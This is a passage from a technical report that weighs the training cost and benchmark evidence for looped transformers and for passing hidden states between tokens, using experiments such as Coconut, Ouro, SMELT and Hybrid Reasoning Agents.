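Post-training used a very small share of training compute until recently. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent 2.664 million GPU-hours on pretraining its V3 model and 5,000 on post-training. That is about 0.2% of the total, although it leaves out the compute used for the separate reasoning models whose abilities DeepSeek transferred to V3. For V3.2, released a year later, a comparison table in *DeepSeek V4* lists post-training compute as more than 10% of pretraining compute. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* notes that xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two were equal.

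The highest figures come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor's Composer 1.5 model used more compute for reinforcement learning than went into pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that a launch graphic attributed about 85% of total compute to Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning. But Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* also describes a stage of continued pretraining, which is as parallel as the original pretraining, so 85% is an upper limit for reinforcement learning. Even at that limit, the model above gives a penalty of 3.9 times for recurrence throughout.

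Cursor also started from another company's model, Kimi K2.5. OpenAI reused its own model, building o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single base, GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Reusing a base model spreads the cost of pretraining, and any penalty on it, over several products.

Most of these shares measure compute, but the cost model needs chip time. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning, for which their appendix gives an even lower range of 1% to 10%. If a laboratory splits its operations equally between the two, and its chips run at 25% of peak in pretraining and 10% in reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning takes 2.5 times as many chip-hours. The penalty for using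 recurrence throughout training then falls from 6.4 times to 4.9 times, which helps Sourbut's argument but is still large.

Whether the share will keep growing is disputed. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues trained small models on chess. For a model with 20 million parameters, they found that the best share of the budget for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) used a simplified mathematical model of training and found that the best share rises and then falls, with pretraining always taking the most. Neither result can be confidently applied to the largest models.

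In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord doubts that reinforcement learning compute can keep growing for long. He estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that it must typically grow 10,000-fold to match the gain from running the model with 100 times as much compute. Companies could manage such increases only because they started from a very low base. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data is thin and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

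### How much of reinforcement learning is generation

The share of training time spent on generation depends mainly on how long the attempts are. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% with fairly short answers and 58% with long chains of thought. When attempts could run to 16,000 tokens, the share was 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model, according to *History Rhymes* (2025), and it exceeded 95% at 32,000 tokens or more.

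*CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports the same pattern within a single project, which trained a model with 30 billion parameters. In a short first stage, generation took 23% of training time and updates took 41%. In the next stage, the model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, and generation took 87%. It is therefore reasonable to assume that generation takes 80% of training time for reasoning models.

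A very high share of reinforcement learning time spent on generation helps recurrence less than it seems to. Updates take so little time partly because a transformer runs them in parallel, and a serial update is unlikely to be much faster than generating the attempts. For a laboratory that spends half its time on pretraining and 95% of the rest on generation, if adding recurrence after pretraining made updates ten times slower, total time would be only 1.2 times as long. If the serial update took three times as long as generation, as in the estimate above, it would be 2.4 times as long.

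Part of generation time is also waste that developers are trying to remove. In one round described in *EfficientRollout* (2026), half the attempts finished within 10 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took about 123 seconds, and the update could not start until it finished. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods for making generation more efficient. As such methods succeed, generation will take a smaller share of the total, and the relative penalty on recurrence will grow.

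### Assigning credit to hidden states

Recurrence has a drawback besides the time it takes. The training program can raise the probability of a written token after a success and lower it after a failure. It can't do this with a hidden state, which is the fixed result of a calculation and has no probability. The program can calculate how a small change in the state would have affected the probabilities of later tokens, but only by working backward through every step in between.

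This gives more precise information about how each hidden step influenced what the model wrote, but information about whether the writing was any good still comes from a single score for the whole attempt.

The program could avoid the serial update by saving every hidden state during generation and treating the saved states as fixed inputs. It could then process all positions in parallel again, and late recurrence would add almost nothing to the cost, so this is the most favourable case for Sourbut's argument. However, error signals would stop at each saved state. The model would learn to use the states it receives, but it would get no direct signal about what to store in them for later. Letting the signals pass through a few steps is a compromise, and researchers would need experiments to find how many steps are enough.

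*Emergent Reasoning via Recursive Latent Reinforcement Pretraining* gives hidden steps their own training signal. The model refines its hidden state several times for each token, and the training program scores a next-token prediction after every refinement. This method suits looping better than it suits a long chain of hidden reasoning, because the intermediate results in such a chain have no correct token to match.

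Long attempts make credit hard to assign even when the reasoning is in text. Cursor reports that its model's attempts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one bad step barely affects the final score. To address this, Cursor inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards the choices it makes with the hint. If the reasoning were hidden, developers could still do this for visible actions, but they would have trouble finding which hidden step went wrong.

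### Exploration without sampled tokens

Reinforcement learning also needs attempts that differ from one another. A widely used method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0, the successes get an advantage of about +1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

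A model's attempts at a problem normally differ because the program samples each token. A model that takes a thousand hidden steps before it writes anything would take the same steps every time. Its attempts could differ only in the final answer, and short answers would often be identical. Developers could add random noise to the hidden states, but the result may not correspond to any sensible alternative line of reasoning, whereas a sampled token is usually one to which the model gave a fairly high probability. The problem mostly disappears in models that keep writing text and pass a hidden state alongside it.

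Those designs still have a problem with precision. Gholipour and colleagues describe how the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with identical weights. In an ordinary transformer, both programs at least work from the same written tokens. With recurrence, a small difference in one hidden state feeds into the next and could grow over thousands of steps.

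### Memory

To send error signals back, training needs the hidden states from the forward pass. For a model with 94 layers and 4,096 values per state, saving one state per layer takes about 0.77 MB per token, or 12.6 GB for an attempt of 16,384 tokens. A transformer needs these states too, but the tokens of one attempt can be enough to use the chips fully, so the training program can finish the update for that attempt and discard its states before starting the next.

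A recurrent model has to process many attempts at once to keep the chips busy, and with 500 attempts the saved states would take 6.3 TB. The program could keep only the states that pass from token to token, which take 134 MB per attempt, and recalculate the rest during the backward pass. That saves memory but adds serial work to the slowest stage.

### Measurements that would improve the estimate

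The most useful figure would be the split of a leading model's chip-hours between pretraining, generation and updates, but companies rarely publish it. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) ask researchers to report the compute for generation, updates and grading separately. In their own small experiments with simple graders, the best results often came when updates took about 72% of the operations. Generation takes most of the time in most of the runs above, so the split in operations should not be used as an estimate of the split in hours.

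Researchers would also need to measure the slowdown separately for pretraining and for updates, at several text lengths and batch sizes. Using a single value of ten for both is convenient but probably wrong. They would also need to test how a model's performance changes with the number of steps that error signals travel back, since this determines whether the faster parallel update is good enough.

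The estimate should also include the cost of experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models made up about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Much of the rest goes to experiments, and a new architecture needs many of them. If recurrence slows these experiments too, a company could spend more on finding a good design than on training the final model.

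A laboratory that pays 1.9 times as much for late recurrence could instead spend the extra money on training an ordinary transformer for longer. Recurrence is worth adding only if it improves the model more than the extra training would, so the comparison has to be between models that cost the same to train.

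## Controlled experiments on looping a model's layers

Researchers have tested looped models against ordinary transformers trained with the same amount of compute. The best results come from running some of the layers twice. Each further loop improves the results less but uses just as much compute.

### How a looped model works

In the most common design, a few entry layers turn the text into hidden states. A shared block of layers then processes these states *r* times with the same weights, and a few exit layers turn the result into a prediction. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) tested a version with two entry layers, four shared layers and two exit layers. With four loops, the model's 8 stored layers perform 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layer computations per token.

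At the start of each loop, the model mixes the entry layers' output with the previous loop's result. When Schwethelm and colleagues removed this step, training failed and the loss stayed at 7.40, compared with 2.79 for the normal design. Many models also rescale the hidden states at the end of each loop to keep them from growing.

A looped model needs a rule for stopping. The simplest is a fixed number of loops. Some developers vary the number at random during training, so that users can choose it later. Others add an exit gate, a small component that gives a probability of stopping after each loop. Training then weights the loss *L* at each exit by the probability *p* of stopping there:

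loss = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ᵣ*L*ᵣ

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, use a different rule, which stops when another pass would hardly change the hidden states.

### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer in 2018. It applied one shared block repeatedly and could stop earlier for some tokens than for others. It performed poorly in Google's 2021 comparison of transformer variants. Looped language models with billions of parameters appeared only in 2025.

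Huginn, a looped model by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It loops the middle four of its eight layers 32 times. Extra loops improved its accuracy, but Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that such a model can take as many operations to train as an ordinary model ten times larger.

*Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares Huginn with a 112-billion-parameter model, a size obtained by multiplying Huginn's 3.5 billion parameters by its 32 loops. This overstates Huginn's compute, because only four of its eight layers loop. Huginn performs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations per token, 16.5 times as many as a single pass through its layers. Its developers reduced training compute further by sending error signals through only the last few loops, so a factor of ten is more plausible than 32.

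Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues trained two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, on 7.7 trillion tokens each, looping the whole stack of layers four times. *Tying the Loop* (2026) reports that they matched ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. But with four loops, the larger Ouro needs about as much compute per training token as an ordinary model of 10.4 billion parameters, so Ouro saved memory but not training compute. The ordinary models it matched were also trained on different data, so it is hard to tell how much looping contributed. *Closing the Loop* (Marchenko, Bezrukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the Ouro team's own small-scale study, a deeper ordinary model did better than a looped one with the same number of operations per token.

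### Truncated backpropagation

Training a looped model normally sends error signals back through every loop. Truncated backpropagation runs all the loops forwards but sends error signals back through only the last few.

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If the model runs *T* loops and the error signals travel back through the last *B*, the shared block needs *T* + 2*B* units of computation per token, where one unit is a single forward pass through the block. With four loops, sending the signals through all four takes 4 + 8 = 12 units, and sending them through only the last two takes 4 + 4 = 8. In tests by Schwethelm and colleagues, sending signals through half the loops cut the whole model's training operations per token by about 30%. This also saves memory, because the program doesn't have to store the intermediate results of the earlier loops.

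The drawback is that training doesn't correct the weights for their effect in those earlier loops. In *Truncate or Not?*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) used nearly 600 training runs to test whether the reduction in compute justifies this. They estimate that in a model with eight loops, sending signals back through only the last two reduces the compute needed to reach a given loss by about a third. But fully training a model with four loops takes the same 12 units of compute, and this gave a lower loss at all five model sizes. The advantage shrank from 0.028 with 60 million parameters to 0.009 with 1 billion, so it may not last in much larger models.

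### What an extra loop is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues compared models with one, two, four and eight loops. They shrank the shared block as they added loops, so that every model performed 20 layer computations per token. Models of the same width therefore cost about the same to run, but those with more loops had fewer distinct weights. The team fitted one formula to 116 training runs:

loss = *E* + *A* × (*N*once + *r*^φ × *N*rec)^(−α) + *B* × *D*^(−β)

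*N*once is the number of parameters in the entry and exit layers, *N*rec the number in the shared block, and *D* the number of training tokens. The other letters, apart from *r*, are fitted constants. The exponent φ measures how much a repeated pass helps. If φ were 1, each pass would be as good as a new block with its own weights, and if it were 0, the extra passes would have no benefit. The fitted value was 0.46, with a 95% range of 0.41 to 0.53.

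The four-loop version of an ordinary 20-layer model with 1 billion parameters has eight distinct layers and about 410 million parameters, including those that mix the entry layers' output back in. Since 4^0.46 = 1.89, its four shared layers are worth about 7.6 distinct ones. Adding the four entry and exit layers gives 11.6 out of 20, so the model performs like an ordinary one with 580 million parameters, but it takes as much compute to train as the one with 1 billion. By the same formula, the second pass through a block is worth 38% of a new block, the third 28% and the fourth 23%.

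The exponent depends on the design. Truncated backpropagation lowered it to 0.38, but the loss still improved because the saved compute allowed training on more tokens. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel versions of the hidden state between loops and mix them, raised it to 0.65.

Xiong and colleagues fitted a formula in which the benefit levels off. With *T* fully trained loops, the shared block is worth this many distinct blocks:

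exp[1.11 × (1 − *T*^(−1.26))]

This gives 1.9 blocks for two loops and 2.5 for four, with a ceiling of about three. The second pass is then worth about 0.9 of a new block, far more than the 0.38 reported by Schwethelm and colleagues, even though Xiong and colleagues followed their architecture and training recipe. One likely reason is that Xiong and colleagues added loops to a model of fixed size, which also made it deeper. Schwethelm and colleagues compared equally deep models, so their figure leaves out any benefit from depth.

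Both groups conclude that an ordinary model needs the least compute to reach a given loss, at least among dense models, which use all their weights on every token. Models that looped twice came closest to matching ordinary ones. A looped model with 344 million parameters slightly beat the best ordinary model Xiong and colleagues could train for its compute budget, which had 471 million parameters, but the looped model used 8% more compute.

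### Equal parameters, equal training and equal inference

Comparing models at equal parameter counts matters most when memory is scarce, as on a phone. This comparison favours looping, because a looped model does more computation with the same number of weights. A laboratory deciding what to pretrain should compare models at equal training compute, while a company serving millions of users also needs to compare them at equal inference compute, the compute used to run the finished model.

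Marchenko and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters and four loops on 310 billion tokens. They trained ordinary models of 1.4 and 3.9 billion parameters on the same data. The larger ordinary model needs as much inference compute as three loops of the looped model. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | 1.4B ordinary | 1.4B, three loops | 1.4B, four loops | 3.9B ordinary |
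|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics word problems (GSM8K) | 69.1 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 38.6 | 57.4 | 60.6 | 58.6 |
| Predicting a program's output (CRUXEval-O) | 6.2 | 17.4 | 16.6 | 18.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46.5 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| Commonsense (HellaSwag) | 57.3 | 58.9 | 59.3 | 67.9 |

The looped model beat an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on all 12 tests. A larger ordinary model that used the same inference compute matched or beat the looped model on every test. The looped model also took 1.4 times as much compute to train as the larger model, so it would probably lose a comparison at equal training compute, which Marchenko and colleagues didn't run.

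Gao and colleagues compared models given equal training time rather than equal numbers of operations. Their Loopie model has 20 billion parameters, uses 2 billion for each token and runs each of its 27 layers twice before moving on to the next. They compared it with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters and 48 layers. Because Loopie stores the intermediate results of fewer layers, each chip could process twice as much text at once and waste less of its capacity. This let Loopie perform about 42% more operations per token in the same time. Loopie did worse than the ordinary model for the first 600 billion tokens, then did better until the test ended at 800 billion. Looping therefore gave better results per hour of chip time, but the test doesn't show that it did so per operation.

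The strictest comparison is *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere. They looped the middle half of a mixture-of-experts model's layers twice, while keeping operations per token, total parameters and the memory for stored keys and values close to those of an ordinary model. In one model, they offset the extra loop by narrowing the hidden state from 1,280 values to 1,056. This removed parameters, which they restored by raising the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288.

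The looped models in *SMELT* reached the same loss as ordinary models with 7% to 10% less training compute at a budget of 10²⁰ operations, and 15% to 18% less at 10²¹. An ordinary model with as many layer computations as the looped one did worse than a shallower ordinary model, so depth alone doesn't explain the gain. In tests of other loop counts on smaller models, three or four loops still beat the ordinary model but did worse than two.

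This fits with the poor result for dense models. For a given number of operations, looping reduces the number of distinct weights a model can have. A mixture of experts can add weights without adding operations, but a dense model can't. Still, the largest *SMELT* runs used only about 2 × 10²¹ operations, so the savings may not carry over to leading models.

Looping can also help small models that are trained for a very long time. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) found that two-loop models trained on 80 tokens per parameter reached a given loss with fewer operations than ordinary models trained on 160. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar pattern at a fixed model size, where the best number of loops rose from one to two and then four as the training budget grew.

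### Adding loops to a trained model

Retrofitting a finished model would avoid most of the cost of pretraining a new one. Running its layers again doesn't work by itself, because they have never had to process their own output. When Marchenko and colleagues looped Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and continued its training, the later loops remained worse than the first. They repaired this by starting each later loop from a mixture:

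input to the loop = *w* × original token embedding + (1 − *w*) × previous loop's output

The token embedding is the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer, and *w* is a single learned number that started at 0.99. The team also gave every loop at least a small share of the training signal. After 60 billion tokens of further training, the looped model scored 71.0% on GSM8K, and the same model trained further without loops scored 66.6%. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model that uses somewhat more compute per token, scored 82.9% after the same training.

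Sukthanker and Cameron (*There Is No Free Loop*, 2026) tested lower-compute retrofits on Qwen3.5 models. For each looped model, they trained a twin without the loop on the same data. They also compared the looped model with the best alternative use of the same inference compute, such as letting the twin write longer answers.

For models with 0.8 billion parameters, looping raised the average score on two mathematics tests from 44.2% to 48.3%, partly because the looped model finished more of its answers. A rule that ends the reasoning shortly before the token limit raised the unlooped model's score to 54% without extra compute. When both models used this rule at equal inference compute, the looped model still scored higher, at 57.3% compared with 54.8%.

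The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters gained nothing. They had room to improve, since the 9-billion model beat the 4-billion one by 6 to 13 points on the harder tests. Sukthanker and Cameron conclude that a retrofitted loop is useful only when a developer can't use a larger model. But they trained the retrofitted models on at most 5.2 billion tokens, so longer training might change the result.

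They also trained a model with 113 million parameters from scratch. Its loss was 3.289 with a loop and 3.308 without. An ordinary model with the same training compute as the looped one reached 3.250.

The table shows how looped models did against ordinary ones on each measure.

| Experiment | Equal parameters | Equal training compute | Equal inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwethelm and colleagues, dense, 2 to 8 loops | Not compared | Behind | Behind |
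| Xiong and colleagues, dense, 2 loops | Ahead | Nearly level | Not compared |
| Marchenko and colleagues, dense, 3 loops in use | Ahead | Not compared | Level or behind |
| Gao and colleagues, mixture of experts, 2 loops | Not compared | Ahead in equal time | Not compared |
| *SMELT*, mixture of experts, 2 loops | Ahead | Ahead | Ahead |
| Sukthanker and Cameron, 113M from scratch | Ahead | Behind | Behind |
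| Sukthanker and Cameron, 0.8B retrofit | Ahead | Behind | Ahead |
| Sukthanker and Cameron, 4B and 9B retrofits | Level | Not compared | Level or behind |

### Why reasoning gains more than knowledge

A model stores facts in its weights, and looping adds no weights. *Tying the Loop* reports that looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits per parameter in tests with synthetic facts. A model with 1.4 billion parameters can therefore hold about 2.8 billion bits, whether it runs its layers once or four times.

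Looping helps a model combine the facts it has. To say where the author of a novel was born, a model must identify the author and then look up the birthplace. In an ordinary transformer, the lower layers may identify the author, but the upper layers can look up the birthplace only if they also store that fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that sharing weights between lower and upper layers helps with such questions, because what the model learns for the first step is also available for the second.

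Several results fit this explanation. In *From Growing to Looping* (2026), looped models with the same inference compute as ordinary ones usually did worse on knowledge, but some did better on simple reasoning tasks. *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026) found that loops mainly helped with mathematics, while added banks of learned memory helped recover performance on commonsense questions. The *SMELT* models, which replaced the lost parameters with extra experts, also led on knowledge. The weakness on knowledge therefore seems to come from having fewer parameters, and designers can correct it.

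Looped models' advantage in reasoning is less certain than it looks. When Schwethelm and colleagues compared models at equal compute, the differences on mathematics word problems and simple reasoning tasks were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Their models were small, at most about 1.1 billion parameters, so the test may have missed a real effect. But some of the large gains in other studies come from comparisons at equal parameter counts, in which the looped model used more compute.

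### Keeping the loops stable

Ouro started with eight loops and cut the number to four after sudden jumps in the loss. Huginn's first large run stalled because its hidden states became the same for every token.

Marchenko and colleagues found that an exit gate can learn early in training to stop after the first loop. The later loops then contribute almost nothing to the loss, so they receive almost no training signal, and the model continues training as an ordinary transformer. This problem is harder to notice because the overall loss looks normal. The team prevented it by raising the learning rate gradually over the first 1,000 steps and strengthening the term that discourages the gate from settling on a single exit. The gate stayed stable in a later run of 1.48 trillion tokens, but reinforcement learning that also adjusted the exit probabilities pushed it back towards early exits.

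Looped models are also sensitive to changes after training. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Rather Than Normalisation Keeps Depth Reusable in Looped Language Models*, removed the step that rescales Ouro's hidden states between loops. On a true-or-false task, the larger model's accuracy at four loops fell from 64% to zero because it no longer produced either permitted answer. Small models trained without this step from the start did at least as well as those trained with it, so the loop apparently has to run as it did during training.

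The same applies to the number of loops. The unmodified Ouro did best at four loops, the number used in training, and fell to 58% at 32. Schwethelm and colleagues cite a similar result for another looped model, Parcae, which stopped improving at about the average number of loops used in its training. Users therefore can't make these models reason much longer in hidden states by adding loops, although a developer could train a new model with more.

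Memory is another obstacle to using many loops, because ordinary training stores results from each one. The models in *Solve the Loop* avoid this problem. A standard transformer makes a first guess, a smaller looped network refines it until it settles, and the error signals pass through only one step at the settled state. A model of this kind with 770 million parameters beat an ordinary 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on twice as many tokens. Looping helps mainly during training in this design, because by the end the first guess was so close to the settled state that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad could remove the loop with little loss of quality.

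### Looping and the four historical factors

Looping keeps training parallel, but how well it suits the chips depends on how designers use it. Loopie needed less memory in training and used its chips more efficiently. Running each layer twice in a row also suits models spread over many chips, because the data doesn't have to travel back to the chip with the first layer. After training, however, each loop normally stores its own keys and values in memory. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate that an 80 GB chip could serve 105 texts of about 4,000 tokens at once with an ordinary model of 1.1 billion parameters, but only 16 if the model looped its shared block eight times.

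Training is reasonably stable with two to four loops and less stable with eight. Software is a minor obstacle when the number of loops is fixed. Marchenko and colleagues ran their model in vLLM at about the same speed as an ordinary model with equal inference compute. If tokens can stop after different numbers of loops, the software needs special scheduling to keep the chips busy.

These factors favour a small number of loops, which would add only moderately to opaque serial depth. Running the middle half of a 60-layer model twice gives 90 layer computations between tokens, compared with 106 in GLM-5.4. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) described accounts of GPT-6 Astra's architecture as rumours, so it was unclear whether the model follows this pattern.

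Methods for saving memory could weaken this limit. The Ouro team reported that all loops could reuse the keys and values from the last loop with almost no loss of quality. Marchenko and colleagues found that this harmed long reasoning in their larger model. They instead let only the last three of four loops share storage, which halved the memory needed. Accuracy on 300 mathematics problems fell by 3.7 points, which was within the margin of error. Both schemes let results pass between tokens without going through the text, so even a model with a few loops could perform a long chain of hidden steps over a whole answer.

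## Controlled experiments on passing hidden states between tokens

Token-to-token recurrence lets a hidden state pass from one token to the next without going through text. Researchers have added it to already trained models of up to 14 billion parameters. They have also pretrained models with it, using up to 2.1 billion parameters when an upper layer feeds lower ones and up to 7 billion when the state stays within its own layer. These models sometimes perform slightly better than ordinary transformers with equal compute. But most of them were trained on chains of only a few hidden steps, so the experiments are weak evidence about models that would reason this way for thousands of steps.

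### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced Coconut at Meta in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). In its hidden mode, the model feeds its top hidden state back in as the next input instead of writing a token. Special tokens mark where this mode starts and ends.

The team taught GPT-2, an already trained model, to pass hidden states between tokens, using problems with written solutions. The model first learned to write each solution in full. The training program then replaced the first written step with one or two hidden steps, later did the same with the second, and continued until only the answer remained in text. The program scored only the remaining text, so a hidden step had to help the model predict what came next but didn't have to reproduce the words it replaced.

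This makes training serial. The model can't compute a hidden step until it has computed the one before, so *n* hidden steps take *n* + 1 passes in a row, or seven passes for the six hidden steps used for mathematics. Storing earlier results avoids repeating work, but the passes still can't run at the same time.

The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) and two logic tests. ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues designed, requires searching through a network of linked statements.

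| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Trained on answers only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's training stages, no hidden steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Coconut's training stages, blank tokens instead | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Internalized chain of thought | 30.0 | 99.8 | 98.2 |

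Coconut did worse than written reasoning on mathematics but much better on ProsQA. Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to hidden states that hold several possible paths at once. In one example, when they made the model switch back to text after one hidden step, it spread its probability over four candidates, with 0.33 on the leading one. After two hidden steps, it put 0.87 on a concept that followed from a different candidate. A written chain of thought would have had to choose one candidate at the first step.

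### Do the hidden steps do the work?

Other results in the table make that explanation less likely. Internalized chain of thought, an earlier method, removes the written reasoning token by token during training until the model answers directly. It uses no hidden steps, yet it scored slightly higher than Coconut on ProsQA. A model trained in the same stages as Coconut, but with blank tokens in place of the hidden steps, scored within half a point of Coconut. The improvement on ProsQA therefore came mostly from removing the written steps gradually.

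Hidden steps did help on GSM8K, where Coconut scored 10 points more than the version with blank tokens. But internalized chain of thought, which uses no hidden steps, came within about 4 points of Coconut. Coconut also needed written solutions during training. When Hao and colleagues trained it with hidden steps from the start, it did no better than a model trained only on answers.

Later researchers tried to give hidden steps a clearer training signal. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes one such method, CODI, which trains a model to match the hidden states of a second model at chosen points in the solution, where the second model reasons in text. Other groups replaced the raw hidden state with a weighted blend of word embeddings. Such blends can be sampled, so reinforcement learning works on them directly. *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) argues that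 this change was unnecessary, because reinforcement learning can also train models that feed back raw hidden states.

### Hybrid Reasoning Agents

*Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest results from adding recurrence to finished models. The work started from Alibaba's Qwen3 base models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The resulting agents switch between hidden reasoning and text, and they need the text to run code and search the web. A small added network converts each hidden state from the top layer into a form the bottom layer can use.

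Supervised training takes two parallel passes, regardless of the number of hidden steps. In the first, the model reads the full written solution and produces a hidden state at every position. In the second, those states replace the written tokens in the parts of the solution that will be hidden. Training rewards the model for keeping each hidden step close to the token it replaced.

For reinforcement learning, the program saves hidden states and treats them as fixed inputs. This avoids the slow serial update, but error signals don't pass from later hidden steps to earlier ones.

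The table gives percentage accuracy for the 14-billion-parameter models. The two text agents had the same base model and training budget as the hybrid agent, and the table shows whichever text agent did better.

| Test | Coconut | Best text agent | Hybrid agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 61.2 | 87.4 | 88.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 15.2 | 43.3 | 45.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 29.3 | 54.0 | 55.1 |
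| Finding information on websites (WebWalker) | 2.0 | 40.5 | 49.5 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 4.2 | 10.0 | 16.0 |

Coconut was trained without reinforcement learning, but it also scored below a text model that had only supervised training and reached 83.8% on MATH500. Coconut's method therefore transferred poorly to a larger and more capable model.

The hybrid agent's lead in mathematics is within the margin of error, which averages 3.8 points. Its lead on tasks that need tools is too large to be noise, but hidden reasoning may not explain all of it. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, the hybrid agent with 8 billion parameters scored 43.7% and the best text agent scored 38.8%. When Zou and colleagues removed a reward for using both code and search, the hybrid agent's score fell to 38.8%, matching the best text agent. On WebWalker, it kept most of its lead without that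 reward.

The hybrid agents finished tasks 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as the text agents and took 35% to 55% fewer steps. A hidden step still needs a full forward pass, and supervised training matches each hidden step to a single token. Most of the speedup therefore probably comes from shorter reasoning, which a text agent might also learn.

To test whether the agents use their hidden steps, Zou and colleagues also altered the steps during MATH500 problems. For the largest model, swapping in hidden steps from a different problem cut accuracy from 88.2% to 48.6%, and shuffling the steps cut it to 76.4%. These drops are good evidence that the steps matter, and the test is better than any in the Coconut experiments.

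In another test, the researchers replaced each hidden state with the embedding of the nearest token, and accuracy fell by only one point, to 87.2%. This suggests that text could have carried almost everything the model needed from the hidden states. That is unsurprising, since training had kept the states close to tokens. A model whose states were less constrained might use their extra capacity, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

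### Pretraining with recurrence

In *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) built recurrence into models from the start of pretraining. Their models still read and write ordinary tokens, but at each position, every layer also receives the previous token's hidden state from an upper-middle layer.

The team avoided serial training with an approximation. An ordinary parallel pass first produces a hidden state for every position. The program then recomputes all the odd positions together, using the stored states of their neighbours, and then all the even positions, using the new odd states. Each position is computed twice, so training takes about twice as much compute per token. That is far less than the tenfold slowdown assumed in the estimates above, but the approximation trains the model to pass information across only two tokens.

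At equal training compute, the recurrent model trained on half as much text as an ordinary transformer but still reached a slightly lower loss. With 24 layers and 2.1 billion parameters, its loss was 0.695 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.699 for the transformer. It took 9% longer to generate each token.

The recurrent model could also read a prompt in one ordinary parallel pass, with no recurrence inside the prompt. This raised the loss on the following text by less than 0.001 compared with exact token-by-token reading. Recurrent models may therefore not need to read long files one token at a time. The small increase also suggests that this model had not learned to build up long chains of hidden computation, at least on ordinary web text.

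Which layer supplies the state seems to matter little. *T²MLR* (2026) recommends a middle layer, because the top layer's state has to be suited to predicting a token. But in tests by Huang and colleagues, the loss was 0.754 with the state from layer 12 of 20, 0.755 with the state from the top layer, and 0.767 without recurrence.

In a follow-up, Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, added one hidden thinking step after every written token. They compared this model with others that run the same number of layers per token in use. At the largest equal training budget, the losses were as follows:

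| Model | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with twice the layers | 0.717 |
| Recurrent model with one thinking step | 0.718 |
| Looped model, two loops | 0.729 |
| PonderLM-2, with a thinking step but no direct link to the next token | 0.733 |

The recurrent model nearly matched the ordinary transformer with about 46% fewer parameters. It also beat the looped model, although it had done worse at smaller budgets. When the researchers cut the link from the thinking step to the next token, performance fell towards PonderLM-2's, so the recurrence accounts for much of the gain. But a recurrent model with twice the layers beat the one with a thinking step by 0.006 at the largest budget. The models had at most 1.3 billion parameters before doubling, and training covered at most four consecutive hidden-state transfers.

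### Exact recurrence in the Recurrent Transformer

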